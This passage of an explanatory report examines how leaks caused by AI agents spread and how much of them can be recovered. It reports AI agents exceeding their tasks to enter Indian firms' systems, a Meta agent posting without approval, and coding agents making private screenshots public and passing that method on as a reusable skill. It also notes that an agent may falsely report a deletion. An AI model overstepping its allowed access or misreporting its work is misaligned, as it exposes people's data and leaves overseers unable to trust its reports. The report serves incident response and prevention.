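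Accounts differ on how the data became accessible. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*, which draws on earlier press reports, states that the agent itself exposed proprietary code, business strategies and user-related datasets. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton says that the agent only gave an answer, which an employee then acted on. The answer was wrong, and acting on it made the data accessible.

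Clayton's version is more convincing because it explains how a forum post could change who had access to a dataset. However, Meta has a motive to blame an employee who should have checked, and it has not published a detailed account. In both versions, the agent posted without approval.

If Clayton is right, an output filter that searched the post for secrets would have found none, since the post contained only bad advice. Meta would have needed a check at the next step, such as a second person approving any change to who can see sensitive data.

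Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that it had found no evidence of exploitation. It has not disclosed who reported the problem, how many employees opened the data or whether any of them kept copies. It was well placed to find out, because a company can examine its own access logs, and it can also order its staff to delete files.

### Indian companies' records

On October 15, 2026, CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, announced that AI agents had entered the live systems of several Indian organisations and read business records containing personal and confidential information. AI companies had been testing the agents, which went beyond their assigned tasks. The organisations had no control over the copies of the records because another company held them.

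The agents got in through the organisations' own earlier leaks. Kanchwala reports in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* that they used credentials (passwords, keys and similar proofs of identity) left in application settings and public code, as well as cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. Agents worked out and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations, so one credential carelessly left in code could lead to several intrusions.

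None of the organisations noticed that AI agents had accessed their systems. Each case came to light only because the AI provider disclosed it after an internal review, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026). The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) adds that the providers came forward voluntarily and that CERT-In did not name the providers or the organisations. The published accounts leave out how long the agents had access.

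The logs of the test runs probably contain whatever the agents read. An affected organisation would want its records deleted from those logs, but the logs are the best evidence of what the agents took. CERT-In advised developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, which helps investigators but makes deletion harder. A provider could meet both needs by keeping a permanent list of the files each agent opened, storing the contents separately under restricted access, and deleting them when the investigation ends.

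### Screenshots on public pages

Some leaks go unnoticed even though anyone can see them, such as the before-and-after screenshots that coding agents put on public pages. Developers use the website GitHub to store code and review each other's changes. People could use a web browser to attach pictures to a proposed change, but agents usually work through typed commands, which had no way to do this. Many agents instead created a public repository (a project folder that anyone can open), put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private discussion.

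*PixelLeak*, a report published by the security company Glow on September 29, 2026, counted more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. The images showed, for example, a utility company's billing records and a financial firm's withdrawal screen for a named client.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent noted in its reasoning that the project was private, so reviewers couldn't see pictures stored in it. It treated this as a display problem and solved it by making the pictures public.

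The practice could also spread from one agent to others. At one software vendor, agents began posting screenshots publicly in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a "skill", a set of instructions they could reuse on every task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release. The company had to remove the skill as well as the pictures to stop its agents from publishing more.

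At about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents at several large organisations found the tool and used it to get round the limit on attachments. A company could prevent this by allowing its agents to run only approved tools.

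Security teams missed the images because they did not check where the images were posted. In 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, and Heaton notes that checks limited to a company's official GitHub pages miss these repositories. Scanners for leaked passwords also missed the images because they only search text. Glow began contacting organisations on September 9, about two months after the software vendor's agents started posting the images. One manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees still had billing screenshots online when Glow got in touch.

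Cleaning up takes more than deleting the visible files. Glow recommends checking the accounts of current and former employees, including images attached to software releases, which don't appear in the ordinary list of files. GitHub also keeps a project's earlier versions, so a deleted picture may still be available in the history. If a stranger has copied a public repository, that copy survives when the owner deletes the original. Nobody knows how many strangers downloaded the images before anyone took them down.

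### Shared ChatGPT conversations

In 2025, search engines made it much easier to find conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Users could create a public link to a chat and tick a box that let it appear in web searches, but some evidently did not realise what the box meant. That July, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared conversations through Google, some of them about health and other intimate matters.

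OpenAI withdrew the option almost immediately and worked with search engines to remove the results. Removing a search result makes a page harder to find, but the page stays at its address until the user or OpenAI deletes it. Anyone who wants a shared chat gone should therefore delete the shared link first and then ask the search engine to update its results.

Neither step affects copies people have already saved. 404 Media reported in August 2025 that a researcher had collected almost 100,000 of the conversations. Henk van Ess, a Dutch investigator, found more than 110,000 in the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages. Both collections were over twenty times larger than Fast Company's count, which included only the results of one set of searches.

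### Takedown at scale

A company with a clear legal claim and good lawyers can demand takedowns as well as ask search engines for help. Anthropic tried this in March 2026, after it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The leak was caused by a human packaging error rather than an AI model, but it is a good test of how much a takedown can recover.

According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held nearly 2,000 files with about 500,000 lines of code. An outsider, Chaofan Shou, quickly spotted it, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub.

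After Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice over leaked code, GitHub blocked a network of about 8,100 linked repositories, many of which were harmless copies of material that Anthropic had deliberately made public. Anthropic called this a mistake and withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 copies of it. If those 97 were the only ones in the network with the leaked code, about 1.2% of the blocked repositories contained it. The share of all leaked copies that the first takedown reached is unknown, because nobody can count the copies on other websites and private computers.

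Some copies remained on other sites, and one developer used AI tools to rewrite the program in Python. Copyright protects how code is written but not its underlying ideas, so a takedown notice is much weaker against a genuine rewrite. A notice also can't undo what readers have learned. Axios thought the most valuable part of the leak was the product plans, such as one for an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away.

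The law firm might have more success removing its memo than Anthropic had removing its code. Few people would want to copy a partner's views on a coating dispute, so if the memo appeared on a public website, a fast takedown could remove it before anyone saved it. The firm also owns the copyright in what its partner wrote. The employee whose illness the memo describes has no copyright in it and would have to rely on data protection law.

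### Passwords and keys

Credentials are the exception, because they are valuable only while a system accepts them. Once the owner cancels a credential and issues a new one (which security staff call rotation), every leaked copy is useless, including copies that nobody knows about.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, rotated its credentials after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Kanchwala reports that the agents had reached several service credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Rotating the credentials made any copies useless, but it did not address the agents' access to the datasets.

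Leaked credentials need to be rotated quickly. In 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks deliberately left Amazon cloud keys on GitHub, and attackers found and began using them within about five minutes. But GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that more than 90% of the working ones it reported to developers still worked five days later. In January 2026 it retested credentials that had been leaked and working in 2022, and 64% still worked.

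GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and some of those keys may open only an abandoned test account. Even so, the figures are bad enough that nobody should assume a leaked key has been cancelled. Cancellation may be delayed because several programs depend on the key and would stop working without it, or because the person who created it has left. Some developers also think it is enough to delete the key from their code, although the code's history still contains it.

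If there is time, the owner can issue a new key, move every program to it and then cancel the old one. If the key is already on a public page, cancelling it at once is safer, though something may break. Either way, the owner then has to check what anyone did with the old key while it worked, since an intruder may have copied files or created another account. CERT-In advises organisations that confirm unauthorised access to treat their systems as compromised until a forensic examination clears them. The Straits Times reports that in separate attacks by criminals using AI tools, victims who hadn't cleaned up fully were attacked again within days.

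AI tools have added to these leaks. In the case Udinmwen reported, the coding assistant that admitted its leak had failed to find its configuration file, so it read all the settings stored on the computer, including live production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system. TechRadar (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that about 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code leaked a credential, twice the usual rate. This doesn't prove that Claude Code doubled the risk, since its users may work on projects that need more credentials. Leaks of credentials for AI services rose by 81% in a year.

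Some rotation of leaked keys is now automatic. GitHub scans public code for keys in recognisable formats and alerts the companies that issued them, and some of those companies cancel the keys immediately. This scanning doesn't catch passwords visible in screenshots or secrets shared in chat and project-management tools. GitGuardian traced 28% of incidents to collaboration and productivity software.

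A key that expires automatically protects its owner even when nobody notices the leak. CERT-In recommends giving each run of an AI agent a separate, short-lived identity. If an agent's key lasts an hour, a copy found the next day will no longer work.

### Who has to be told

Leaked personal data can't be replaced the way a password can, so the people it concerns may need a warning. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must notify its regulator of a breach without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that handles data for somebody else, as AI providers often do, must notify its customer without undue delay. Article 34 requires the responsible organisation to tell the affected people as well if the risk to them is likely to be high.

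That second duty, to contact people individually, does not apply if the data was unreadable to outsiders, for instance because it was encrypted, or if later measures mean that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. The organisation initially decides this itself, but it must record every breach, and the regulator can overrule its decision.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. With a few exceptions, it presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information has been compromised. The assessment must consider at least four things:

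- what the information was, and how easily it could identify someone
- who received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

A recipient's assurances count towards the last of these. If a hospital's agent emails a record to the wrong clinic, and the clinic states in writing that it has destroyed the record and will not use it, the hospital may conclude that it need not notify the patient. A clinic has privacy duties of its own, so its assurance carries more weight than a stranger's. The hospital should still ask how the clinic deleted the record, because if an AI agent handled the deletion, it may have reported one that never happened.

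HIPAA would not cover the memo about the coating dispute, because a manufacturer's employment records fall outside it. The GDPR could, because the employee works in Germany and the regulation gives health information special protection. European regulators' guidance also lets an organisation consider whether it can trust the recipient to follow instructions. Opposing counsel have professional duties and could lose their licences for breaching them, so a written confirmation that they have locked the memo away would lower the risk to the employee.

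The Meta leak is harder to assess because Meta has published too little for an outsider to judge the risk to the people concerned. The duty to notify under the GDPR depends on that risk. ComplexDiscovery reasons that Meta had no duty to notify anyone because nobody had mishandled user data, but under the GDPR unauthorised access to personal data is itself a breach.

### What incident reports leave out

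Basic facts are missing from most of these cases.

| Leak | Known length of exposure | Who noticed first | Known about copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | At least 20 days | Customers | Nothing public |
| Meta | Almost two hours | Not disclosed | Meta found no evidence of exploitation |
| Indian organisations | Not disclosed | The AI providers | Nothing public |
| Screenshots | Possibly two months at one company | Glow | Downloads unknown |
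| ChatGPT conversations | Unclear | Fast Company, publicly | Two collections of roughly 100,000 each |
| Claude Code | Copied within hours | Chaofan Shou | Copies and a rewrite survive |

Outsiders drew attention to all three leaks that strangers could see. When an agent emails a memo to a single recipient, strangers can't come across it, and both the sender and the recipient may have reasons to keep quiet. Public records therefore probably include far too few leaks of that kind. The Indian cases are on record only because the AI providers reviewed their own tests and volunteered the results.

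In a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by the security company HiddenLayer, cited by ComplexDiscovery, nearly a third said they did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the previous twelve months. Even a complete list of incidents would not give a leak rate, because nobody counts the tasks that agents finish without a leak. Laboratory tests can measure a leak rate, but only for the tasks they include.

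Researchers can estimate how many public leaks a search has missed by comparing it with a second, independent search. Suppose the first search finds 300 affected organisations, the second finds 200, and 60 are on both lists. The second search has then found 20% of the first group's organisations. If it also found 20% of all affected organisations, the total is about 1,000. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches are likely to find the same easy cases. Glow's count of 300 organisations comes from a single search, so it gives only a minimum.

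Companies also judge for themselves whether they have contained a leak. Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic each issued a reassuring statement about what had not happened. Each had better evidence than outsiders, but also more reason to interpret it favourably. "No evidence of misuse" can mean that investigators examined complete logs and found nothing, or that there were no logs to examine. A customer can ask which of these is true, how many accounts opened the data, and whether anyone independent has checked.
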